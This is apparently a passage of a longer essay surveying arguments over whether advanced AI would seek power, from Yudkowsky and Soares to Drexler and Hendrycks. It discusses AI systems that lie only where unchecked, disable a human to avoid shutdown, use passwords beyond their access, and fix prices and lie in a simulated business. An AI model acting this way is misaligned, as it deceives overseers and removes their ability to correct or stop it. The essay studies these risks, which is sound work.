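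Thorstad also expects mistakes about goals to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in more varied conditions. An agent trained only on a simple game may learn to value keys more than chests, but any current language model can explain why that would be a mistake.

A system can make a mistake even when it can explain why it is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that language models will say that feeding a person's delusions is harmful and unethical, and that some have done it anyway. They admit they can only speculate about why. A model might lose access to what it knows six hours into a conversation, or it might be pursuing something other than friendliness, such as a certain kind of user satisfaction. Either explanation weakens Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding, since even a system that only loses hold of its ethics during a long task isn't safe. But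 neither establishes the extreme indifference to human disempowerment that Thorstad asks for.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even small errors in an AI's goals would be enough for it to work against people, because almost any goal can be achieved more efficiently without them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* gives the example of chess, where a person and an AI together play worse than the AI alone. If a superintelligence wanted varied advice, it could design a range of minds that would take fewer resources to run than humans. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds that even an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them, and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

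It might seem that an AI which cared about people a little would leave them a little. The supplement answers with a mathematical point, using a remark of Russell's. An optimiser whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. A simple example shows that even variables it does care about can end up at zero. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between its own project, which gets x, and people, who get y, and values the result as

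V = 3x + 2y, with x + y = 100.

Suppose an AI divides 100 units of resources between its project (x) and people (y) to maximize V = 3x + 2y. It cares about people two-thirds as much as it cares about its project, but its best choice is still x = 100 and y = 0, because each unit it moves from people to the project raises V by 1. The result can change if each extra unit is worth less than the one before. With V = 3 ln x + 2 ln y, the best choice is x = 60 and y = 40. Yudkowsky and Soares say that many real problems resemble the linear case, but whether an AI's preferences would resemble it depends on what training produces.

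Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't find the 40 units very reassuring either. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any concern it had for people. Humans who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise alter people. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until someone wished for everyone's destruction. Or it might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions. People survive in several of them, so the examples support a fear of permanent disempowerment better than the extinction claimed in the book's title.

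### Refusing to seize power without sharing human aims

Carlsmith, who was about to start work at Anthropic, thinks it quite plausible that trained systems will have alien motives. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a world optimised extremely hard for a slightly wrong goal would be worth almost nothing to people. But according to the classic argument, even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over, because it could then bring about a better future. So alien motives don't by themselves determine whether an AI would try to take over, though they do determine what it would do with the world afterwards.

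Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mix of drives would try to take over, because at least one drive is likely to be open-ended, meaning that the AI could always satisfy it a little better with more matter and energy. If an AI had 50 independent drives, each with a 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. With three drives, it would be 14 per cent. Carlsmith doubts that training must produce so many different drives. Even if it does, one open-ended drive gives the AI some reason to take over, which its other motives may outweigh.

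Carlsmith thinks the motive that matters most for safety is a refusal to take rogue actions. This refusal applies to the action itself, not its long-term results. Someone who refuses to lie in this way won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. The scheduler could want short queues for very strange reasons and still be safe, as long as it reliably refused to use passwords that nobody had given it.

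An AI's refusal to seize power needn't depend on exactly the human concept of honesty. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Schmonesty may keep the AI from seizing power if honesty would have, provided the two agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about far-fetched examples and both be trustworthy in practice.

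Carlsmith compares rejecting actions that break the rules to recognising pictures of cats. An image classifier can sort unfamiliar photographs well even though its idea of a cat isn't quite ours. Choosing the best possible future for the universe is more like searching for the most catlike image possible, which is a harder test because the search would exploit any flaw in the classifier's idea. Carlsmith knows of no good argument that a slightly altered rule would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking, and thinks the case for doom needs one.

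The essay admits that the comparison has limits. Image classifiers still make mistakes on specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, and a system that might destroy the world must be far more reliable than one that sorts photographs. Alien motives also make it harder for people to predict how a system will apply its rules in a new case. And if one of the system's drives gives it a reason to behave well only until it has enough power, its good behaviour in tests will be misleading.

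An AI may also obey a rule but find a way around it. A scheduler that refuses to use the password might persuade someone in the other group to run its jobs, or write a second program without the rule. The more routes to power an AI has, the less each prohibition helps. This problem doesn't depend on alien motives, since an AI with ideal human scruples could also look for a route that violated none of them. Absolute rules aren't a good solution, because an AI that gave infinite weight to never lying might become obsessed with the tiniest chance that something it said was false. If the rules have only limited weight, a large enough gain might outweigh them.

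Yudkowsky and Soares think the combination won't last. They say an AI that accepts correction even when this changes what it will do in the world needs "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", which they expect to be hard to maintain as the AI becomes more capable. Carlsmith is more hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, whose options developers can still restrict, but he calls relying on superintelligences with strange drives "extremely scary". He proposes using the earlier systems to help find a way to build superintelligence that doesn't depend on such drives.

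## The view that it depends on how the mind was built

Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange drives from any system developers grow by training. Byrnes is about as pessimistic about superintelligence, but doesn't think today's language models are ruthless. He attributes the difference to where a system gets its skill.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes admits that ruthlessness is a strange and specific thing to predict, since almost nothing is a ruthless sociopath. His argument is that an AI picking its actions at random would have practically no chance of founding a company or inventing a new science, so if an AI does succeed, something must explain how it found the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI may be a consequentialist planner, or it may have learned to predict what a skilled person would do, and do the same. He argues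 that planners are ruthless by default, while imitators mostly aren't because they copy people, and most people aren't ruthless.

Some readers asked how Byrnes knew there were only two methods. He replied that ordinary programming can also achieve impressive things, but that he knows of no third method with a plausible chance of reaching superintelligence. That is a reasonably fair description of the field, but mixtures are harder cases. Today's language models, for example, learn both by imitation and from reward.

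### How a penalty for lying can teach concealment

Suppose the laboratory's scheduler writes a report every morning, and its trainers deduct 10 points whenever they catch a false one. Hiding a failed job in the report gains it 3 points. If the trainers catch a false report with probability p, lying changes the expected score by

3 − 10p,

so it pays to lie whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 per cent. The trainers meant to teach honesty. But the scheduler can raise its score either by lying less or by lying only where nobody checks, and a good enough search will find both. A penalty of 100 points lowers the threshold to 3 per cent without removing it.

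This is how "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes thinks the same thing happens to kinder-sounding objectives. A planner rewarded when a person is happy has a reason to drug that person by force. He says anyone who built such systems before language models became the main approach will know the problem from experience. In a longer essay, *Foom & Doom 2*, he mentions a program that paused a game of Tetris forever so that it could not lose.

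A reader objected that honesty might score better than watching for chances to cheat, if such chances are rare and the punishment is severe. The reader said that pretending to care about friends would lose them, because people are good at reading one another. Byrnes answered that keeping two stories straight is easy, as when we discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks lying tires most people because it upsets them. A system that only pretended to be honest could copy anything an honest system did to earn reward, so training would at best favor neither.

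Byrnes says this reply assumes that overseers can't read the system's thoughts. If they could, he would expect them to find scheming, and he fears that training against what they found would teach the system to hide it. The argument shows that reward alone doesn't support honesty where lies go unnoticed. It doesn't show that an honest system will start to lie, so it matters a great deal whether the system was honest to begin with.

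### Why people, and their imitators, are different

Byrnes credits social instincts with keeping most people from being ruthless. These instincts make it feel good in itself to be kind, to fit in and to have others think well of us.

*Foom & Doom 2* gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. Someone without social instincts would learn that the queue leads to ice cream in a few minutes and that nobody minds if you join it. This person might understand Ahmed's wishes perfectly well, as a hunter understands an animal's, without caring about them. Most people would also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or stay away if they thought the queue was for losers.

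Byrnes is trying to work out how to write a reward function that would do for a machine what these instincts do for people, which he calls an unsolved problem. He also calls the human example suggestive but not conclusive, because growing up to be decent may require a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed.

Pretraining avoids the problem by turning what the network observes directly into what it does. When the next letter in a document is "a", training adjusts the network so that it outputs "a" in that context. Imitation in people depends on wanting to imitate. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A pretrained network needs no such wish, and it picks up human habits, including decent ones, as it learns to predict text.

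In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six arguments to the contrary. Their conclusion doesn't automatically extend to a system that began as an imitator and then went through a great deal of reinforcement learning.

### How much of a language model is imitation

Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of a language model's competence to imitation, and supports this with a partly invented example. Before any training, a network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing some difficult proof. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI preferences to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30 per cent. Pretraining has then multiplied the chance by 10⁴⁷, and everything after it by only 300. Measured in powers of ten, pretraining accounts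 for 47 of about 49.5, or 95 per cent, of the improvement. This is slightly less than Byrnes's figure, but it still supports his view that most of the competence comes from imitation.

Training that adds little to a model's competence can still change its character a lot. Byrnes sorts a model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the chance arose, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. As an illustration, pretraining might produce these in the proportions 45, 5 and 50. Training on human preferences removes the third kind but can't separate the first two, which look the same, so their shares grow to 90 and 10. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes expects this to increase the treacherous share and reduce the nice one.

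Apart from the general argument, his evidence for this last step is that heavy users reported more lying and cheating from reasoning models than from earlier models. He grants that early training tasks contained bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and that developers will presumably fix them. He doesn't know whether better methods could prevent the harm to character entirely.

Byrnes concludes that one of two things will happen, and he expects the first. Language models may keep getting their powers mainly from imitation, in which case they will never get far beyond what people have already worked out, and somebody will eventually build superintelligence with a system that learns by reinforcement from the start. Or somebody will find a way to take language models far past the human data. Byrnes thinks only consequentialism could do that, so the result would also be ruthless by default.

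### Whether imitators can leave human knowledge behind

The dichotomy depends on the premise that imitation can't get far beyond its data. Byrnes proposes a test of this in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. The test is whether millions of language models, left in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore for the equivalent of thousands of years, would build anything like the science and technology that humans built over the last thirty thousand years. He thinks language models as we know them could not do it.

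Byrnes's reason is that understanding has to be in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. A language model passes what it reads through a fixed number of layers for each word or part of a word it writes, then starts again for the next. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, so the model would have to work its way from matrices to eigenvectors within those few layers every time. A student's brain changes over weeks of studying the same book, so she comes to understand sentences that made no sense to her at first. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail at questions that go beyond the textbooks, though he noted in March 2026 that nobody had tried the experiment.

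One reader thought the model could write explanations for itself as it went, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write ones it would find easy to use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* similarly holds that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights in most practical work. Byrnes argues only that copying people who learn doesn't teach a system to learn as they do, and he warns readers not to conclude from his post that language models can't possibly scale to superintelligence.

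Two results from November 2026 count against the broader premise. In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had come up with no useful new conceptual frames. In June, the mathematician Terence Tao expected people to keep the creative parts of large projects while AI did most of the technical work, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article that Willison (2026) quotes. Then in November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The same month, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the work of multiplying two large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication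 Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected n², so the model can't have reached its result by repeating what an expert would have said.

These results refute the premise if it means that language-model systems can't make important discoveries that are absent from human writing. They don't pass the sealed-box test, because people had built the fields and posed the problems, and solving a famous problem is different from inventing one field after another for centuries. Some of that difference may matter less than Byrnes thinks, because human knowledge also grew as each generation taught the next, and developers can train new models on what earlier ones discovered. Byrnes expects such a process to lock in its mistakes and get worse, but in mathematics, at least, a proof checker can reject them.

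The results also do not show that imitation deserves the credit. If pretraining had raised the chance of the invented proof only to 1 in 10³⁰, it would have accounted for 20 of the 49.5 steps, or 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning for most of the rest. The finished proof would look the same. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, according to Marks and colleagues, so it is quite possible that language models are going beyond human data in the way Byrnes's second branch describes.

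That would preserve the either-or, but it depends entirely on the claim that going beyond human data makes a system ruthless. Byrnes argues that a system that keeps learning by itself needs some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, and that this standard acts as an objective whose pursuit eventually overrides whatever niceness came from pretraining. A proof checker is such a standard, but unless it has a bug, it accepts only valid proofs, so a model gains nothing by trying to deceive it. A model could become a far better mathematician without ever being rewarded for a lie. In the scheduler's morning reports, however, a lie can be rewarded. The amount of reinforcement learning a system receives is therefore only part of what matters, and the argument is strongest for tasks where the trainers are easy to fool.

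### Characters learned from human text

If imitation makes language models decent because people are mostly decent, it should also give them people's other qualities. Several of Byrnes's readers thought his view of people was too kind, and one said that even people who aren't sociopaths are often ruthless once they hold power. Byrnes accepts that an AI could be callous and cruel without being a sociopath.

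Marks and colleagues give a small example of what a model has to learn to predict human text. They prompted the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the start of a story in which Linda wants an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a vice-president's job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A network that can write this has some grasp of ambition and of how people hide it.

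Amodei bases his case against the inevitability of power-seeking on this kind of inheritance. He thinks the pessimists' argument rests on an unstated assumption that an AI pursues one narrow goal and works out everything else from it. He says Anthropic's research has found that models are psychologically much more complicated. They acquire a wide range of human-like motives from pretraining, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do its tasks, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

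The desire for power may be one of the inherited motives. Amodei suggests that an AI might have a power-hungry personality, just as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than they care about the mastermind's aims. For such an AI, power would be a final goal.

Amodei therefore doesn't find his own picture very comforting, although he denies that misalignment is even probable from first principles. Models develop many kinds of strange behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be persistent and coherent, some will be destructive, and in a very capable system the combination could be catastrophic even if nobody had predicted how. He doubts that other AI systems would reliably keep a dangerous one in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models may fail together. His claim is weaker than the pessimists' and easier to defend, but it offers no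 way to estimate the risk, which he describes only as having "a measurable probability".

Based on this diagnosis, Amodei's remedy is to shape the model's character. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes a good AI for the model to imitate, as a child might imitate a hero in a book. At the start of 2026, Amodei thought it feasible to train Claude by the end of that year to almost never go against the spirit of the constitution.

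Several findings support the idea that an assistant's character comes from pretraining. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a half-sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal of making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training would encourage this, whereas paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover. The result is not evidence that the model had a secret goal, because the researchers supplied that premise. It does suggest that a model draws on its pretraining data when it has to fill in what an AI might want.

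Other researchers have studied the networks' internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that makes a trait stronger or weaker when researchers push the activity along it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions for four traits in the language model OLMo-3 after 0.22 per cent of its pretraining. Later training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase the directions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of several models when they acted as the default assistant and when they played other characters. The difference lined up with the main way the characters differed from one another. Marks and colleagues add that the same axis exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

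An assistant need not resemble any one of those people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the view that developers assemble its character from fragments of many speakers, and warns that the result may have values nobody intended. For example, the assistant could combine a lawyer's caution with a novelist's idea of a vengeful machine.

Later training may still add something of its own. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promised it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a repugnant one if it came up tails. They had the model write the rest of the user's message, including the result. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Post-training had evidently affected how the model wrote the user's lines as well as the assistant's.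 The assistant's preferences may have influenced the rest of the text, or the underlying network may have acquired preferences itself.

A system could even deceive people without containing a deceitful character. Suppose a network can play a character called Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and another called Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would be telling the truth. In the second case, training has shaped the choice between characters, so someone who examined each character separately would find nothing wrong.

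### What to expect as reinforcement learning grows

Byrnes expects more reinforcement learning on consequential tasks to make language models behave worse when nobody is checking, however pleasant they were at first. He has also said what would count against his view. He would definitely be confused by a system that learned by reinforcement alone, from a random starting point, and did not turn out psychopathic. He would probably be confused by a decent system whose reasoning had drifted out of any recognisable language. He would perhaps be confused if models began to get results that their base models had no realistic chance of reaching, something like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, even with clever sampling. A language model that made great discoveries and stayed decent would not be an example of the first case, because it started from human text.

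If later training mainly selects a character, misbehaviour should still look human, and it should depend on what the training implies about the model. If developers have told a model that cheating on a task is fine, cheating gives it no reason to adopt the character of a cheat. The permission should have much less effect on a planner that has only learned which actions are rewarded. Experiments that vary the instructions during training can test this.

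Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which summarises work by Marks and colleagues, acknowledges that post-training might give models goals beyond those of the character, and that longer and more intensive post-training might make them less like characters at all. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their account predicted behaviour no worse after post-training grew in 2025. They cite mixed evidence on how much post-training adds. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, while in another, small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. They think the account might fail first where human characters offer little guidance, for instance in a system that directly runs equipment in hundreds of factories.

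Bad behaviour alone often doesn't show which account is right. When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. A planner would do that if it increased profits, and so would a model playing a greedy merchant.

The accounts also disagree about whether developers can preserve a system's good character while it goes on learning. Byrnes expects new knowledge to dilute it. If a system eventually trains on nine times as much of its own material as material from people, the human share falls to a tenth, and it keeps falling as the system learns more. One of his readers proposed continuing the character training throughout. If it made up a tenth of every new batch, its share of the new training would not shrink. Whether that is enough probably depends on the rest of the training, especially how often it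 rewards undetected lies.

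## The view that the drive for power comes from biological evolution

Byrnes thinks evolution gave people the instincts that keep most of them decent. Other writers point out that evolution also gave people their appetite for power, and they conclude that a machine with no evolutionary past will lack that appetite unless something puts it there. A mind's origin matters on this view too, but as a reason to worry less about non-human minds.

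The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, that the fear of power-seeking machines confuses intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection is a competitive process, so it produced human brains that can reason and that also want to dominate rivals and amass resources. Pinker compares the fear that intelligent machines will enslave us to a fear that jet planes will swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He says a designed system could just as easily use its intelligence to serve people, like the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which ingeniously barbecue themselves for people to eat.

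The article also cited the narrow abilities of AI programs in 2018 as a reason for reassurance. One program captioned a picture of an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac. That reason no longer holds, but the argument about motives doesn't depend on it.

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece for Scientific American. They argued that we tend to associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win social rank. But in their view intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that doesn't itself create a wish to dominate. AI systems never had to survive in order to reproduce, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that nothing in the selective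 pressures or learning algorithms that shape AI would produce a human-like desire for power.

Pinker's premise is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom adds that power is useful for almost any goal. The laboratory's scheduler did not evolve from ancestors that survived by seizing machines, which is a good reason to doubt that it has a drive to acquire machines for their own sake. It may still log in to the second cluster because the extra machines would help it finish the simulations.

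### Elephants, orangutans and people

LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence, because some of the cleverest animals are not the most domineering. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females don't seek dominance, and the males fight occasionally over access to females. LeCun and Zador add that people who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

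The elephants are the best of these examples because males and females of one species presumably have similar intelligence but gain different amounts from winning a fight. This suggests the structure of competition matters more than intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly traces dominance hierarchies to group life, in which the strongest animal has first claim on scarce food.

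However, LeCun and Zador cite no studies for these claims and give no measurements of intelligence or dominance, so the link with testosterone is more of an impression than a finding. Their remark about people is even weaker because very intelligent people are rare in any large group. Most power-seekers would therefore not be very intelligent even if ambition tended to increase with intelligence. A proper test would compare individuals or species of different intelligence that live in similar social conditions.

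The animal examples also concern rank over rivals, which is only one kind of power. An orangutan that doesn't want to rule others still looks for food and avoids being killed. Pinker has joked that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke approvingly in an essay for Human Progress, but admits in a note that women also have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let others meddle with their goals. So even good evidence that intelligence can exist without a drive for dominance would not settle whether intelligent agents protect themselves and their goals.

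### The robot that fetches coffee

When LeCun posted his article online, Stuart Russell replied that a machine needs no survival instinct to protect itself. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell described a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to new situations and rewards with known probabilities. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

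Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance that the human intervenes is q. The expected value is 1 − q if the robot leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot therefore does best by pressing the button, however small q is, and doesn't need hatred or a love of power to do so.

Zador objected that a real robot would have to account for retaliation. In the model, this means adding a penalty, c, for pressing the button, so that the robot gains by pressing it only if c is less than q. Russell answered that this changed the example, like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the twos might have been a three. He was right about the purpose of the example, which shows that a machine with no evolved drive for power can still have a reason to take control. LeCun and Zador's article had inferred the lack of a reason from the lack of a drive. But the example doesn't show how often, for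 a real machine, the penalty for disabling someone would be smaller than the risk it removes.

LeCun's main replies were about design. He argued that the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and that its makers could add new terms to the objective when problems appeared. He compared the worry to fearing cars on the assumption that nobody will fit brakes. If these measures failed, he argued, a second machine built only to stop the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

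LeCun also mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell replied that Facebook's engineers weren't stupid, yet they had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He granted that they had fortunately been able to reset it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, trying to find common ground, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

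The article had argued that machines were likely to be safe because natural selection had not shaped them, but LeCun was now relying on the competence of the people who build them. Pinker makes a similar shift. He says that if someone told a system brilliant enough to rewire brains to maintain the water level behind a dam, it would not flood a town to do so, since working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. That fits badly with his first argument, because if understanding is separate from wanting, a machine could understand the request perfectly and still want something else.

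In his Human Progress essay, Boudry gives a more specific answer to the coffee robot, proposing that every goal be conditional and limited in time. The system would pursue a goal only while it is running, and subject to further instructions. Developers might add that any resistance to shutdown reduces the reward to zero. This works in Russell's model, because pressing the button is then worth nothing and leaving it alone is worth 1 − q. But the problem Byrnes raised about lying applies here too. In training, developers can withhold reward only for resistance they detect, so the system may learn something different from the rule in the model.

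### What selection acts on

The engineer Eric Drexler accepts that selection shapes AI systems as well as animals. His essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) is about what that selection acts on.

Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal that doesn't survive to reproduce passes on none of its genes, so every living thing descends from ancestors that stayed alive long enough to copy their DNA. Self-preservation is therefore a precondition for every other ability an animal has.

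In machine learning, developers select parts and methods. They keep the parameter settings that reduce errors on training tasks, the network designs that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that leads to the behaviour they want. Training can continue from a half-trained network, whereas a dead animal can't reproduce. Laboratories can also adopt good ideas from each other's published papers, but separate animal lineages can't copy each other's adaptations. Drexler says that developers aren't optimising for an individual system's own survival in any of this.

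Much of what an organism must do is optional for an AI system. People can copy it, update it and start it when they need it, and it can persist without acting. Copies of one deployed system can share what they learn, so knowledge accumulates even though no single copy lasts. Drexler calls the expectation that intelligent systems will behave like animals the "creature frame". He prefers to treat intelligence as a resource that people can organise.

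Drexler's closest biological comparison for AI systems is with domestic animals. People bred dogs for work and companionship, cattle for docility and milk, and horses for strength, and many of the resulting traits would be a handicap in the wild. Developers likewise keep AI systems that users find useful and pleasing. This doesn't fully reassure Drexler, because he fears systems that become extremely good at giving people what they seem to want. Social media algorithms held people's attention, as their makers selected them to do, and he blames them for addiction and polarisation.

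Drexler allows for exceptions, which he calls "contingent agency". A system may pick up self-preserving behaviour from human writing, from reinforcement learning, from a design that keeps its goals in place, or from a company's pursuit of profit. He thinks people can correct these causes more easily than a drive at the system's foundation. He says that training a system to win a game with reinforcement learning doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. That seems right when each game stands alone. But on a task that lasts for days, a system that is switched off halfway gets no reward for finishing. If the training includes interruptions that the system can prevent, it may reward preventing them, even though nobody was selecting for survival.

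Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. Those who think capable AI must be dangerous have to show that dangerous autonomy emerges in every sufficiently capable system, while their opponents need only one way of building capable systems that keeps them bounded and steerable. He suggests dividing large projects as human organisations do, by assigning planning, decision, execution and monitoring to different parties. In the laboratory, one system could propose schedules and a person could approve any new machines. A second system, with passwords for only one cluster, would run the jobs, and a third would check the logs.

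If such an arrangement works at high levels of capability, it refutes the claim that AI will *inevitably* seek power. For safety, it matters more whether the systems people actually build will seek power. One laboratory's secure system doesn't protect anyone from another laboratory, which may prefer to give a single agent full access because it is quicker. Carlsmith's argument also requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, so a single safe design doesn't answer it. Drexler says that his approach reduces risks without eliminating them, and that arguments from instrumental convergence are correct when their conditions hold.

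### Whether competition would breed selfish systems

In Drexler's account, people select AI systems, but the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will gradually take this choice away from them. He expects companies and armies to adopt the most effective agents they can get, because those that hold back will lose to those that don't. An agent that can break the law without getting caught has more options than one that never breaks it, so it will do better whenever an undetected offence would give it an advantage. An agent that a firm depends on for its daily work will outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they spread a system's design at the expense of others, whatever the system intends.

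He doesn't expect the usual checks on selfishness to protect people. Animals and humans often cooperate because they can return favours, but people would have little to offer systems that were better at everything. Animals also make sacrifices for close relatives, but an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. It also wouldn't be enough for some developers to build considerate systems, because others could outcompete them with less considerate ones.

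Hendrycks bases the argument on three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet all three, but ask how closely it resembles evolution in the wild.

The first condition is variation, which means that the individuals in a population must differ. AI systems do, because companies train different models and customers adapt them to different work. In animals, much of the variation begins with random errors in copying DNA, which generally occur at most once per ten billion letters copied. Engineers, by contrast, usually have some idea of what a change to an AI system will do before they make it.

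The second condition is heredity, which means that offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many offspring they leave. New models reuse the code, data and designs of older ones, so this condition also holds, though loosely. Boudry and Friederich note that companies borrow from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch, which disrupts the lines of descent and weakens selection. The selfish trait itself must also carry over. The laboratory's next scheduler may learn the same habit of borrowing passwords if the laboratory trains it on the same flawed tasks, but the habit may disappear if the laboratory repairs them.

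The third condition, differential fitness, requires some variants to leave more copies than others. AI systems clearly meet it, because users adopt some models widely and developers retire others.

Meeting the conditions doesn't tell us which traits will spread. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a population. If copying is faithful, it says that

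change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is how strongly each system shows a trait, w is how many copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. The covariance is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Selfishness therefore spreads if selfish systems get copied more, and it declines if they get copied less.

Blind selection and breeding both satisfy Lewontin's conditions, and Hendrycks sets the difference between them aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference determines whether the result is selfish. In blind selection, whatever survives and multiplies goes on to the next generation, whereas in breeding somebody chooses what reproduces. Breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing, so many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated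 with safe, however, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI.

A hypothetical market for schedulers shows how the two processes can mix. If 1 per cent of schedulers borrow passwords and finish sooner, laboratories that see only the finished jobs might copy them 1.2 times as often as the rest. The ratio of borrowers to non-borrowers would then grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, and after 25 rounds about half of all schedulers would be borrowers. The laboratories would have spread password borrowing without intending to, even though they chose which schedulers to copy.

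Suppose the laboratories now audit their schedulers and discard every borrower they catch before copying the rest. The borrowers' share falls if the audits catch more than one in six of them, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. But a borrower that the audits can't catch still multiplies at the full rate, so weak audits may remove only the borrowers that are easy to detect.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) derives a similar threshold in a formal model. In the model, some AI systems use part of their resources to serve people, while others use all of theirs to replicate. People can favour the helpful systems by giving them resources or restoring them after failures. If people target this help too inaccurately, selection favours no helpful behaviour, even when AI systems can't restore themselves.

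### Which process describes AI development now

Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market can make a technology safer. Passengers care about crashes, so airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, under strict regulation. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. AI also differs from aviation in who can be harmed. A plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, but when an AI scheduler borrows another group's cluster, its customer gets the results early and someone else bears the loss.

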